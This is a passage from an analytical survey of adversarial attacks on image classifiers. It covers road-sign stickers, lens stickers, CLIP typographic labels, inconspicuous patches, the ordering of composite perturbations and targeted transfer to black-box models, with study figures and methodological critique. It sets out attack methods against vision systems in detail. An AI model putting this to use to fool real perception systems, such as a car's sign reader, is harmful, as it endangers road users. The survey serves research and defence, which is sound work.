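| Stop sign, black and white stickers | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign, poster with a changed arrow | US signs | Stop | 11 of 15 | not tested |
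| Microwave, one sticker | Inception v3 | Phone | 9 of 10 | not tested |
| Coffee mug, one sticker | Inception v3 | Cash machine | 10 of 14 | not tested |

The fixed positions for the signs ranged from 5 to 40 feet away and from straight ahead to an angle of 60 degrees. With so few positions, even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of 78%. All five failures of the graffiti stickers were at 10 feet or closer, where the camera sees the rest of the sign in more detail. The mug's four failures, by contrast, were all at 24 inches or more.

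### From the test track to the street

These experiments show convincingly that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier when the distance and angle change, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen to a car in traffic.

The biggest limitation of the tests by Eykholt and colleagues is that they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it in the same way as in training. When they used random crops that contained most of the sign, the targeted success rate of the black and white stickers fell to 70% on the US-sign classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still seldom gave the right label, with error rates of 90% and 100%.

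A car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it. Lu and colleagues tested the altered stop signs on object detectors, which do both, and reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the attack failed. An attack that works on a classifier therefore doesn't automatically work on a detector. Within about two months, though, Eykholt's group had extended its method to fool YOLO, a widely used detector.

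The drives were also easy compared with real traffic. The car approached on a straight track at no more than 20 miles per hour, and a phone recorded the video. The attackers had full access to the classifiers' weights and did not establish whether the method would work without it.

Taking a majority vote over many frames would correct a car's occasional classification mistakes, but if 85% of the frames get the same wrong label, the result of the vote will be wrong too.

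### A sticker on the camera lens

An attacker can alter the camera instead of the object. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small coloured dots on transparent film and stuck the film over a lens. The dots are too close to the lens to be in focus, so each opaque dot becomes a blurry, translucent spot in the picture. Together, the spots form an overlay that covers the camera's entire view.

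They modelled each dot with the blending formula, using a mask that fades with distance from the centre:

m = exp(−d^β), with d = (distance from the centre)² / r²

The radius r sets the size of the dot and β sets how sharply it fades. In one of their examples, the opacity a is 0.3, β is 1 and r is 40 pixels. The dot's colour then makes up 30% of the pixel at the centre, 11% at 40 pixels from the centre and about 0.5% at 80 pixels. To add several dots, they apply the formula once per dot, each time to the previous result.

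Many settings of this model describe dots that nobody could print. Li and colleagues therefore worked backward from real dots:

1. They fixed a camera in place and photographed a scene with and without a printed dot on the lens.
2. They adjusted the model until it turned the clean photograph into the one with the dot as closely as possible.
3. They repeated this for 50 dots in different colours and settled on one opacity, radius and fade for all of them.
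4. They kept the ten colours that most often caused errors when they placed a single dot at random.

After this, the attacker can choose only the position and colour of each dot. With a grid of 45 by 45 positions and ten colours, each dot has 20,250 options. The search tries every option for the first dot, keeps the best, and then does the same for each of the other dots. It repeats this cycle until the loss stops improving. Gradient descent then makes small corrections to the positions. The attacker cannot add fine detail, because printing a smaller dot makes the spot in the picture fainter but not smaller.

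Each sticker is designed to make the classifier predict one target class for objects of one source class. The first row of the table below comes from a simulation on different ImageNet photographs of keyboards. The other rows come from videos of single objects, filmed through real stickers. All the tests used six dots and a ResNet-50.

| Test | Target | Target reported | Correct class | Other class |
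|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, simulated | Mouse | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Keyboard, video | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard, video | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| Street sign, video | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Street sign, video | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug, video | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% | 24.3% |

Surprisingly, the physical stickers did better than the simulated ones. This is probably because each video has 1,000 frames of a single object, so the frames are far from independent, whereas the simulation covered many different keyboards. The simulated rates are probably a better guide to how a sticker would perform on new objects. Across 50 random pairs of source and target classes, the simulated rate averaged 31%.

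Li and colleagues' main targeted success rate, 49.6%, comes from a simulation with ten dots on only one pair of classes, keyboard and mouse. One dot reached 27.9% on the same pair and seven reached 38.2%, so more dots help, but they also make the sticker easier to notice. When the researchers allowed any colour and opacity, a simulated overlay changed the prediction from "street sign" to "projector" on 83% of images. Much of the attack's weakness therefore comes from the physical limits of printers and lenses.

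### Overlays that protect photographs

People can also use overlays to protect their pictures from unwanted classification. In *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021) designed overlays for photographs that people store online. The overlays are meant to make face recognition software fail while still letting the owner recognise the picture and restore it.

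The program uses a secret key to pick a few pictures, typically three, from a set of about 30. It cuts each into blocks, shuffles the blocks, averages the shuffled pictures and blends the average over the photograph. The researchers recommend an overlay opacity of 0.55, which gives the photograph a weight of 0.45. If a pixel of the photograph is 0.8 and the overlay pixel is 0.3, the result is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.525. The owner can regenerate the overlay from the key, subtract 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 and divide by 0.45 to recover 0.8, apart from small rounding errors.

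Every photograph gets its own overlay, because someone with several photographs under the same overlay could separate it from them. For ten stored pictures, with four used in each overlay and 12 blocks per picture, the paper gives 7.3 × 10³¹ possible overlays, but its formula contains an error. The correct number is 210 × (12!)⁴, or about 1.1 × 10³⁷.

These overlays aren't designed to produce a particular class. The program makes them without using a classifier or computing a gradient, and any failure to recognise the person counts as a success. The online service Clarifai recognised about 82% of the original celebrity photographs. It could identify fewer than 7% of those under overlays with small blocks and an opacity of at least 0.55. Averaging more pictures made the overlay look like random noise and weakened it.

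Rajabi and colleagues also tried the overlays on an ordinary image classifier with 200 classes. Even after they retrained it on overlaid pictures, it was only 32.1% accurate on such pictures, compared with 68.5% on clean ones. These results don't show that a random overlay could produce a chosen label, because it destroys information about the right class without adding any about a particular wrong one. In Hirano and Takemoto's tests of universal patterns, random patterns reached a given target less than 1% of the time.

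### Written labels that mislead CLIP

An attacker may need only a pen and paper to fool CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the picture "iPod".

The attack works because CLIP learns to give a picture of a word an embedding close to the word's own. It learns this because many of its training pictures contain writing, on things such as packaging, signs and book covers, and their captions often repeat the words. CLIP also multiplies the similarities between a picture and the class names by about 100 before applying softmax, so a small shift in similarity can greatly change the probabilities.

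Suppose an apple has a similarity of 0.28 to "apple" and 0.20 to "iPod". After multiplication by 100, the gap is 8, and "apple" gets a probability of over 99.9%. If the note changes the similarities to 0.25 and 0.29, "iPod" is ahead by 4 and gets about 98%.

In the blending formula, the note is a patch with an opacity of 1, and p is a picture of the word written on it. The attacker doesn't need gradients, access to the model or training images, only a guess at the class name. Changing the target is also unusually easy, because the attacker only has to write a different word. The method depends on the model having learned to connect writing with meaning, so a classifier trained only on photographs and class numbers is much less vulnerable.

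"iPod" is an error if the task is to identify the object, but not if the task is to read the note. A fair test should include a note with an unrelated word, to separate the effect of the writing from the effect of covering part of the apple.

### Less visible patches

Most patches are easy to see. Dutta and Zhang set out to make patches that people wouldn't notice, even though the attacker may change the pixels inside them by any amount. Their attack fits each patch to one image and needs the classifier's gradients.

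The attack first chooses a position that matters to the classifier's current prediction and has a busy texture, where people are bad at noticing changes. The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels underneath (p = x in the blending formula), so the image is unchanged at first. The attack then adjusts the patch to lower the loss for the target class and raise the loss for the true class, with a penalty on changes in smooth areas. At each step it averages the gradient over the three colour channels, which is meant to keep each pixel's basic colour while its brightness changes.

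The table shows how the attack's success depends on patch size. The attacked model was Swin-B, a version of the Swin transformer. The similarity score compares the patch with the pixels it replaced (1 means identical).

| Share of image covered | Targeted success rate | Similarity inside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.64 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.78 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.85 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.90 |
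| 10% | 98.1% | 0.92 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.97 |

Larger patches succeeded more often and were also harder to see, because the attack could spread the necessary change over more pixels. Small patches succeeded less often partly because the attack was limited to 1,000 steps. For patches covering 6% of the image, 3,500 steps raised success from 94.2% to 98.6% but slightly reduced similarity.

In one study, 28 viewers with machine learning backgrounds picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for patches made with ordinary PGD and a budget of 16/255. The result is more convincing because these viewers knew what to look for, but they only judged images on a screen.

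There is much less evidence that the patches work when printed. Dutta and Zhang printed some and reported an average success rate of 70% on five pictures each of five kinds of object. The test was untargeted, so it doesn't show that a printed patch can produce a chosen class. The printed patches also started from a picture of a sticker instead of the pixels underneath, so they weren't meant to be invisible.

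### Sturdier patterns

In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) describe another way to make patterns that survive printing. They argue that ordinary perturbations rely on fragile features, which predict a class well but disappear with a little noise. Their attack, robust feature coverage, uses features that withstand noise, such as a swan's neck and beak rather than the texture of its feathers.

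The attack starts with pictures of the target class and an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a list of features and can decode them back into a picture. The attack adjusts the features until several classifiers still recognise the target after it adds noise to the decoded picture. It then weakens the features that matter most for the original image's class, adds the target's features and decodes the mixture. Finally, it applies the blending formula with the decoded mixture as p. It also optimises the mask to cover no more of the image than necessary, and a transparency setting controls the opacity.

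The researchers tested 1,000 digital images, each with a random target. They also printed 100 of the attacked images at 10 by 10 centimetres and photographed them with a phone from 10 centimetres away. The table gives targeted success rates on two of the networks they used to compute the attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50, digital | ResNet-50, printed | VGG-16, digital | VGG-16, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
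| Copy/Paste, a patch | 88% | 37% | 78% | 49% |
| TPA, a textured patch | 88% | 41% | 95% | 55% |
| RFLA, reflected light | 87% | 44% | 90% | 48% |
| CleanSheet, a perturbation | 84% | 46% | 99% | 51% |
| Robust feature coverage | 100% | 87% | 99% | 92% |

Printing roughly halved the success of the older attacks on ResNet-50, which suggests that digital results in general may overstate how well attacks work in print. The camera also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 60%. Robust feature coverage lost far less of its success, and its printed images were classified as the target more often than printed unaltered images were classified correctly.

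The advantage held as the phone moved back. The average success rate on the three networks used to compute the attack was 83% at 10 centimetres, 78% at 15 and 74% at 20. At an angle of 45 degrees, the success rate fell to 22% on networks that the attacker hadn't used. These distances are much shorter than the 5 to 40 feet of the road-sign tests, so the results are better evidence of whether the attack survives a printer and a phone camera than of whether it works across a street.

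Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can perceive robust features, so they limit the mask and the opacity. If faint but recognisable parts of the target remain in the picture, some of the attack's success may come from ordinary recognition, as with an ambulance in the background of a picture meant to be labelled "ambulance". A control with plain, faint pictures of the target, like the toaster picture Brown and colleagues tested, would help to separate ordinary recognition from the attack's own effect.

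## Does the order in which perturbations are applied matter?

A picture can go through several changes before a classifier processes it. Someone may put a sticker on an object, photograph it through a spotted lens, save the picture as a JPEG file and then add computed noise. An attacker who combines several kinds of perturbation is making a composite attack, and may be able to choose their order. (The ordered top-K attacks of Paniagua and colleagues put classes in order, not perturbations.)

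Order makes no difference if the attacker only adds fixed patterns and no pixel value leaves the valid range. Adding pattern A and then pattern B to an image x gives x + A + B, which is the same image as x + B + A, so the classifier gives it the same label. Order also makes no difference for two opaque patches that don't overlap, because neither changes the pixels that the other replaces.

### Clipping, blending and covering

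Many combinations of perturbations aren't plain additions. The table shows the final value of one pixel in four cases.

| Perturbations | Original value | In the order given | In reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten by 0.2 (at most to 1), halve | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Brighten by 0.2 (at most to 1), darken by 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Half-opaque white overlay, half-opaque black overlay | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
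| Noise of 0.03, patch with a value of 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

In the first case, brightening takes the pixel from 0.9 to 1.1, clipping returns it to 1, and halving gives 0.5. Halving first gives 0.45, and brightening then gives 0.65. The results would differ even without clipping (0.55 and 0.65), because halving the pixel also halves any brightening that came before it. The second case shows that clipping alone can make the order matter.

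For ordinary noise, clipping has little effect. If two fixed patterns each move every value by 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, the order matters only for values that start fewer than 8 levels from black or white, and only where one pattern brightens and the other darkens. For example, a value of 250 ends at 247 if it is brightened first, but returns to 250 if it is darkened first.

Order matters more for overlays, because each one weakens everything beneath it, including earlier overlays. By the blending formula, swapping two overlays changes a pixel by the product of their opacities times the difference between their values. If both have an opacity of 0.3, the later one has a weight of 0.3 and the earlier one 0.21. Swapping them can change a pixel by up to 0.09, or about 23 levels, which is more than the usual limits on noise.

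Applying a patch after noise erases the noise beneath it, whereas adding noise after the patch alters the patch. The rest of the image is the same in either order. If the patch covers 5% of the picture, the order affects only those pixels, but they carry the patch's attack.

The effect of changes to colour and position can also depend on their order. In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) give the example of converting a picture to greyscale and pasting in a region of another picture. If the conversion comes first, the pasted region stays in colour. They considered 46 such operations, which have 46! (about 5.5 × 10⁵⁷) possible orders, and mostly avoided the problem by applying each operation to the image separately.

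Physical attackers have less choice about the order, because a sticker on a road sign is always there before the photograph is taken and compression always comes after.

### Fixed patterns and recomputed ones

An experimenter can test whether order matters in two ways. The first is to compute patterns A and B once and apply them in both orders. Any difference then comes from effects such as clipping, blending and covering. The second is to compute each perturbation on the image produced by the previous one. Reversing the order then changes the perturbations themselves, so the predicted label may change even if the attack only adds noise.

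How much recomputing matters depends on the network. If the logits are weighted sums of the pixels, the gradient of the target's logit is the same for every image, so an attacker who raises that logit always gets the same pattern. Order then matters only because of clipping. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so the second perturbation can adapt to the first, but not vice versa. Going last also helps an attacker who continues until the classifier predicts the chosen class, since nobody changes the image afterwards.

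In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with JPEG compression and the one-step untargeted attack on a ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Compressing the attacked images raised accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%, probably because compression removed some of the fine detail in the attack. When they instead computed the attack on images that were already compressed, accuracy was only 8.46%.

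This comparison exaggerates the effect of order. One of the study's tables reports 10.03% accuracy for the same attack on uncompressed images, close to the 8.46% on compressed ones, so most of the drop from 23.38% probably comes from a larger attack budget. At equal budgets, compressing first helped the attacker slightly, lowering accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Compression after the attack has a larger effect and favors the classifier considerably.

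A defender can also apply the last perturbation. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* runs an untargeted attack on an already attacked image until its label changes. Many attacked images lie just across a decision boundary from their original class, so the new label is often the correct one. The researchers report consistent results against various attacks, including targeted ones. They expected targeted attacks to be harder to undo when the classifier gave the target class low confidence on the original image, because reaching such a class takes a larger perturbation.

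### A written label, then pixels

Soon after OpenAI's researchers fooled CLIP with a handwritten "iPod" note, Fort tested a pixel attack on images that already had a written label (*Pixels still beat text*, 2021). He pasted photographs of handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images. A "BIRD" sticker on a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the image as a bird. Fort then added a faint perturbation, computed on the stickered image to target "frog", and CLIP classified the result as a frog.

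When each sticker gave the correct class, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose from 87.37% to 100%. A small pixel perturbation could still easily change its prediction to another class.

The perturbation could override the sticker without altering it. In one example, a "DEER" sticker on a picture of a bird made CLIP classify it as a deer, and Fort chose "automobile" as the new target. CLIP gave "automobile" 98% when he perturbed the whole image and 96% when he perturbed everything except the sticker. Perturbing only the sticker, with the same budget, was less effective and in many of his tests didn't change the label.

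He also moved the perturbed sticker to other photographs. CLIP then predicted each photograph's own class, with slightly higher probabilities for "deer" and "automobile". The perturbation depended on the image he had computed it for, so reusing a fixed pattern can give very different results from recomputing it.

Finally, Fort alternated between two targets by putting a "TRUCK" sticker on a picture of a cat, perturbing the result toward "dog", adding another "TRUCK" sticker, and so on. The label seemed to follow whichever change came last. That fits the idea that the last change has an advantage, but Fort showed only two examples and gave no success rates. Each round also added another sticker, and he fitted only the pixel perturbation to the current image. He didn't apply one fixed sticker and one fixed perturbation in both orders, so the effect of order alone remains unknown.

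### Searching for the most harmful order

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents a composite attack that automatically chooses the order in which it applies perturbations. The attack combines noise with changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Each perturbation has its own limits, such as 10 degrees of rotation in either direction, a brightness change of 0.2, or noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

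The attack works as follows:

1. It starts with some order of the perturbations.
2. It picks a random strength for the first perturbation and adjusts it in ten signed gradient steps to raise the loss for the true class.
3. It applies that perturbation and repeats the procedure for the next one, starting from the altered image.
4. It stops if the classifier makes an error. Otherwise it updates the order and tries again, for up to five rounds.

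Hsiung and colleagues call step 2 component-wise projected gradient descent. It is PGD applied to a single number, such as the angle of rotation, which changes by 2.5 degrees at each step and stays within its limit.

Six perturbations can be applied in 720 different orders. Trying them all would take a long time, and an order is a discrete choice, so it has no gradient. The researchers therefore represent the order as a table of weights, with one row for each position and one column for each perturbation. Every row and column adds up to 1, which makes the table a doubly stochastic matrix. If each row and column contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the table describes exactly one order.

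To improve the weights, the method builds a temporary image. At each position in the order, it applies every perturbation separately and averages the results using the weights in that position's row. The loss on this blended image has a gradient with respect to the weights. The method adds this gradient to the table, takes the exponential of every entry, and alternately rescales the rows and columns until each again adds up to 1.

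Suppose there are only two perturbations, rotation and noise, and all weights start at 0.5. If the gradient is 0.4 for "rotation first" and "noise second" and zero for the other two entries, the new table is:

| | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second position | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The attack would then rotate the image before adding noise. With more perturbations, the largest weights in two rows may fall in the same column. The attack therefore uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that gives each perturbation its own position and maximizes the total weight.

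The next table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. "Noise" means the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, on images with computed noise. "Composites" means training on composite attacks in random order.

| Dataset and training | Five without noise, random order | Five without noise, searched order | All six, random order | All six, searched order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
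| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, composites | 69.9% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 31.2% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, noise | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, composites | 43.5% | 38.9% | 18.5% | 11.8% |

Searching for an order makes the attack stronger than using a random one. On the noise-trained networks, about a third as many images survived all six perturbations with the search as with random order on CIFAR-10, and about two-fifths as many on ImageNet. Ten repeated runs on CIFAR-10 confirmed that the difference wasn't due to chance. Extra attempts shouldn't explain it either, because random order gets the same number of rounds in the published algorithm, with a new shuffle in each.

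It is less clear how much of the gain comes from order itself. Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting the strengths of all the perturbations at once. Against the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, this succeeded on 72.0% of images, while adjusting them one at a time succeeded on 95.8%. A perfect joint search could choose the same strengths and so never do worse, which means the shortfall must come from the difficulty of the search. Some orders may likewise do better because they are easier to search, not because they allow more harmful images.

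Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) provide further evidence for this in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*. They allow a perturbation to appear more than once and divide its range among the repeats, so two rotations may turn the image by up to 5 degrees each. On ImageNet, going from three steps to five, with rotation and saturation each used twice, raised untargeted success from 23.8% to 35.5%. A single rotation of up to 10 degrees can already reach every angle that two rotations of up to 5 degrees can, so the gain probably comes largely from adjusting the angle again after other perturbations have changed the image.

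Chaining attacks also complicates the limit on how much an image may change. In *DAASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025), each stage mixes the results of several noise attacks and passes the mixture to the next stage. If each stage may change a pixel value by up to 8 levels, three stages can change it by up to 24. For a fair comparison with a single attack, the limit must apply to the total distance from the original image.

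### Noise first or noise last

Hsiung and colleagues also tested pairs of perturbations on ImageNet, applying noise before or after one other change. The table gives the share of initially correct predictions that each attack turned into errors.

| Other perturbation | Noise-trained network, noise last | Noise-trained network, noise first | Composite-trained network, noise last | Composite-trained network, noise first |
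|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% | 60.8% | 56.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% | 59.7% | 57.2% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% | 64.2% | 57.6% |

In every pair, applying noise last worked better than applying it first, by 3 to 9 points on the noise-trained network. The standard network isn't informative about order, because noise alone already fools it on every image.

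The likely reason is that noise added last is fitted to the final image and reaches the classifier unchanged, while a rotation applied after the noise moves it to different pixels. A later contrast change rescales the noise. Multiplying all pixel values by 0.7 shrinks noise of 4 levels to 2.8, but multiplying by 1.3 enlarges it to 5.2, so later changes don't always weaken the noise.

The attack recomputed the perturbations for each order, so these gaps reflect both damage to the earlier noise and the advantage the second perturbation gains by adapting to the first. Applying the same noise and the same rotation in both orders would separate these effects.

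*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes a web demonstration for exploring order effects. Users rearrange blocks that represent the perturbations and compare the resulting images and a noise-trained network's predictions. They can see that order can change a prediction, but they can't tell from a few examples how often this happens.

CARBEN also ranks classifiers by their accuracy under composite attacks, and this ranking differs considerably from rankings based on noise. One CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy was 66.10% under AutoAttack but only 4.88% under all six perturbations. Across ten leading classifiers, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.38, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few classifiers.

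### Training on composites

A defender against composite attacks has to prepare for sequences as well as single attacks. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against many kinds of attack, distinguishes between average performance over a set of attacks, performance against the worst single attack, and performance against the worst sequence. The worst sequence is at least as harmful as the worst single attack if each perturbation can also leave the image unchanged.

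Hsiung and colleagues' defence, generalized adversarial training, starts with a noise-trained network and continues training it on composite attacks. Against all six perturbations, applied in an order chosen by search, the defence raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 18.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.8% to 11.8% on ImageNet. The gains were much larger without noise in the sequence, from 21.3% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0% to 38.9% on ImageNet.

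The training also made the networks weaker against noise alone. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell from 49.2% to 38.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.9% to 20.9% on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.0% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.4% to 60.0% on ImageNet. The weaker defence against noise explains why the composite-trained network made more errors than the noise-trained one in several of the two-perturbation tests. The training helps against colour changes and rotation, but a defender who mainly expects noise would be better off without it.

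Searching for the order during training improved robust accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy under all six perturbations from 18.8% to 21.8%, while training time on eight graphics processors rose from 16 hours to 28. For ImageNet, the researchers used only random order to save time.

They nevertheless call both the order search and the gradient steps essential, based on a test with a larger network. Training on images with random strengths and random orders gave a robust accuracy of at most 9.8%. Training with gradient steps and random orders gave 20.1%, and adding the order search gave 21.9%. These figures are good evidence for the gradient steps but weak evidence for the order search.

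### A patch in a noisy picture

Even random noise can make an adversarial patch more effective. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) combined ten existing patches with three kinds of random noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). On ResNet-18, the patches alone had an average success rate of 46.11%, which rose to between 77.20% and 78.31% with noise. On ResNet-50, which wasn't used to compute the patches, the rate rose from 7.04% to about 30%. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was much harder to fool, but the success rate on it also rose, from 0.71% to about 5%.

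Kumar and Agarwal don't define the success rate. It is probably the share of images that the classifier assigned to the patch's target class, because it is much lower than the error rate. With the patch alone, ResNet-18 classified 29.78% of images correctly, so its error rate was about 70%.

They also don't make clear whether the patch or the noise came first in this test. For their main dataset, they added noise to images that already had a patch. But they measured success on a different set of 5,000 images, and the discussion describes attacks "applied on noisy images", which suggests the opposite order. They report no comparison of the two orders, so the rise from 46% to 78% is evidence that patches and noise work well together, not that order matters.

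There are no results for noise without a patch either. Some of the fall in accuracy must therefore come from errors the noise would have caused without the patch. The rise in success is more informative, assuming success means predicting the target class, since random noise seldom produces one particular class out of 1,000. The noise may weaken the evidence for the correct class while leaving the larger shapes in the patch recognisable. Reversing the order would change only the pixels inside the patch, so the effect may be small, but the study doesn't test this.

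### Aiming a sequence at a chosen class

The composite attacks of Hsiung and colleagues are untargeted. They look for the order and strengths that raise the loss for the true class y as much as possible:

maximise loss( last perturbation( … first perturbation(x) … ), y )

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target class t and minimises the loss:

minimise loss( last perturbation( … first perturbation(x) … ), t )

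The targeted version of the attack subtracts the gradient instead of adding it, both when adjusting the strengths and when updating the table of weights. It must also continue until the classifier predicts the target class t, instead of stopping at the first error.

The untargeted success rates are a poor guide to how well this would work. Hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation give the attacker one number each to adjust, while noise on a 224-by-224 colour image gives 150,528. Adjusting five numbers may be enough to move an image out of its true class, but is unlikely to be enough to move it into an arbitrary class out of 1,000. The noise would probably have to produce most of the change towards the chosen class, which would make it even more important to add the noise last.

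No published study seems to have systematically measured how often the same perturbations produce the target class when applied in different orders, or to have tested two patterns with rival targets in both orders. Fort's alternation between "truck" and "dog" comes closest.

Arithmetic suggests what such a test would find. Suppose one pattern is designed to make the classifier predict "owl" and another to make it predict "fox". If both are fixed, faint noise, the two orders give nearly identical images, so the label should almost never depend on order. If both are overlays with an opacity of 0.3, the later one has a weight of 0.3 in the final image and the earlier one 0.21, so the classifier should predict the later one's class more often. If both are opaque patches in the same place, only the later one remains visible. If each attacker computes new noise on the current image, the classifier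 should usually predict the last attacker's class, provided the limit on the noise is high enough to let that attacker cancel the other's changes.

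## Can a targeted attack succeed on a model the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients can rely on transfer from a surrogate model, or query the victim model many times and work out from its outputs which changes help. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that known black-box methods generally don't guarantee success.

### Why errors transfer more easily than labels

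Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five ImageNet networks on 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations computed on one network caused errors on 61% to 95% of the images on another. Targeted perturbations "almost never transfer with their target labels". The untargeted perturbations were large, changing pixel values by a root mean square of about 23 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Changes of less than 2 levels still fooled the network they were computed on but transferred poorly.

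In a 2017 contest, one team tested ten-step targeted attacks on 1,000 images. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the attacks lowered the accuracy of networks other than those used to create them, but almost never made those networks predict the chosen class.

The usual explanation is that networks have similar boundaries around a given class but assign different classes to the regions beyond them. Liu and colleagues found that the boundaries around an image's original class line up well across networks, even though the networks' gradients are almost perpendicular. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) points out that the regions of the other classes differ much more. A perturbed cat picture may therefore be classified as "owl" by the surrogate but as "fox" by the victim, which counts only as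 an untargeted success.

Untargeted results can also make transfer look better than it is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that noise of 16/255 may cause errors by damaging the picture, without exploiting any weakness the two models share. Damage alone rarely makes a model predict one particular class, so targeted transfer is the stricter test. At 4/255, most attacks in their tests almost never made another model predict the target class.

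When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation's size, the patterns began to look like the target class. They infer that targeted transfer relies on features that many networks, and people, recognise, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with fragile ones. This fits the methods that work best, most of which stop the attack from relying on quirks of the surrogate.

### What raises targeted transfer

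Early researchers mostly ran attacks for 20 steps or fewer, which was enough for untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 300 steps and compared cross-entropy with the logit loss on 1,000 images, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates on the victim model.

| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
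|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

At 20 steps, the two losses give similar results in most rows. The logit loss does better with more steps because it keeps raising the target class's score. Weng and colleagues averaged 71.8% over five runs of the first test, so the result is reproducible.

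The choice of surrogate matters at least as much as the loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 make good surrogates because of their skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. Success also depends on the target class. With the logit loss, it fell from 83.8% for the second most likely class to 52.8% for the least likely one. With cross-entropy, it fell from 89.9% to 25.1%, so anyone who tested only easy targets would have chosen the wrong loss.

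All of these attacks also used three older techniques:

- **Momentum** adds earlier gradients to the current one, so that the direction of the steps changes less abruptly.
- **Random resizing** shrinks or enlarges the image and pads it differently at each step, before the surrogate processes it.
- **Shifting** is meant to make the pattern work when the image moves by a few pixels. In practice the attacker smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, which has roughly the same effect as averaging over shifted copies.

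Only random resizing gave substantial targeted transfer by itself, although combining all three techniques worked best. Momentum steadies the steps but doesn't aim them more accurately at the target class. Resizing helps more because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions in the surrogate stops working when the image changes size.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, found that resizing over a wider range, without the padding, worked better than the standard version. Under the principle they call self-universality, a perturbation that works on many altered copies of one image resembles a universal perturbation, which works on many images, and transfers for similar reasons. Their full method also rescales separate blocks of the image and adds other transformations. It made the classifier predict the target class on 79.8%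 of images, averaged over 14 victim models, and took 0.41 seconds per image.

Peng and colleagues report that targeted attacks almost never transfer without transformations, whichever loss is used, and that the choice of loss makes only a small difference. The first finding is convincing, but the second is too general. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, changing the loss while keeping the same transformations raised the success rate from 42.6% to 72.5%.

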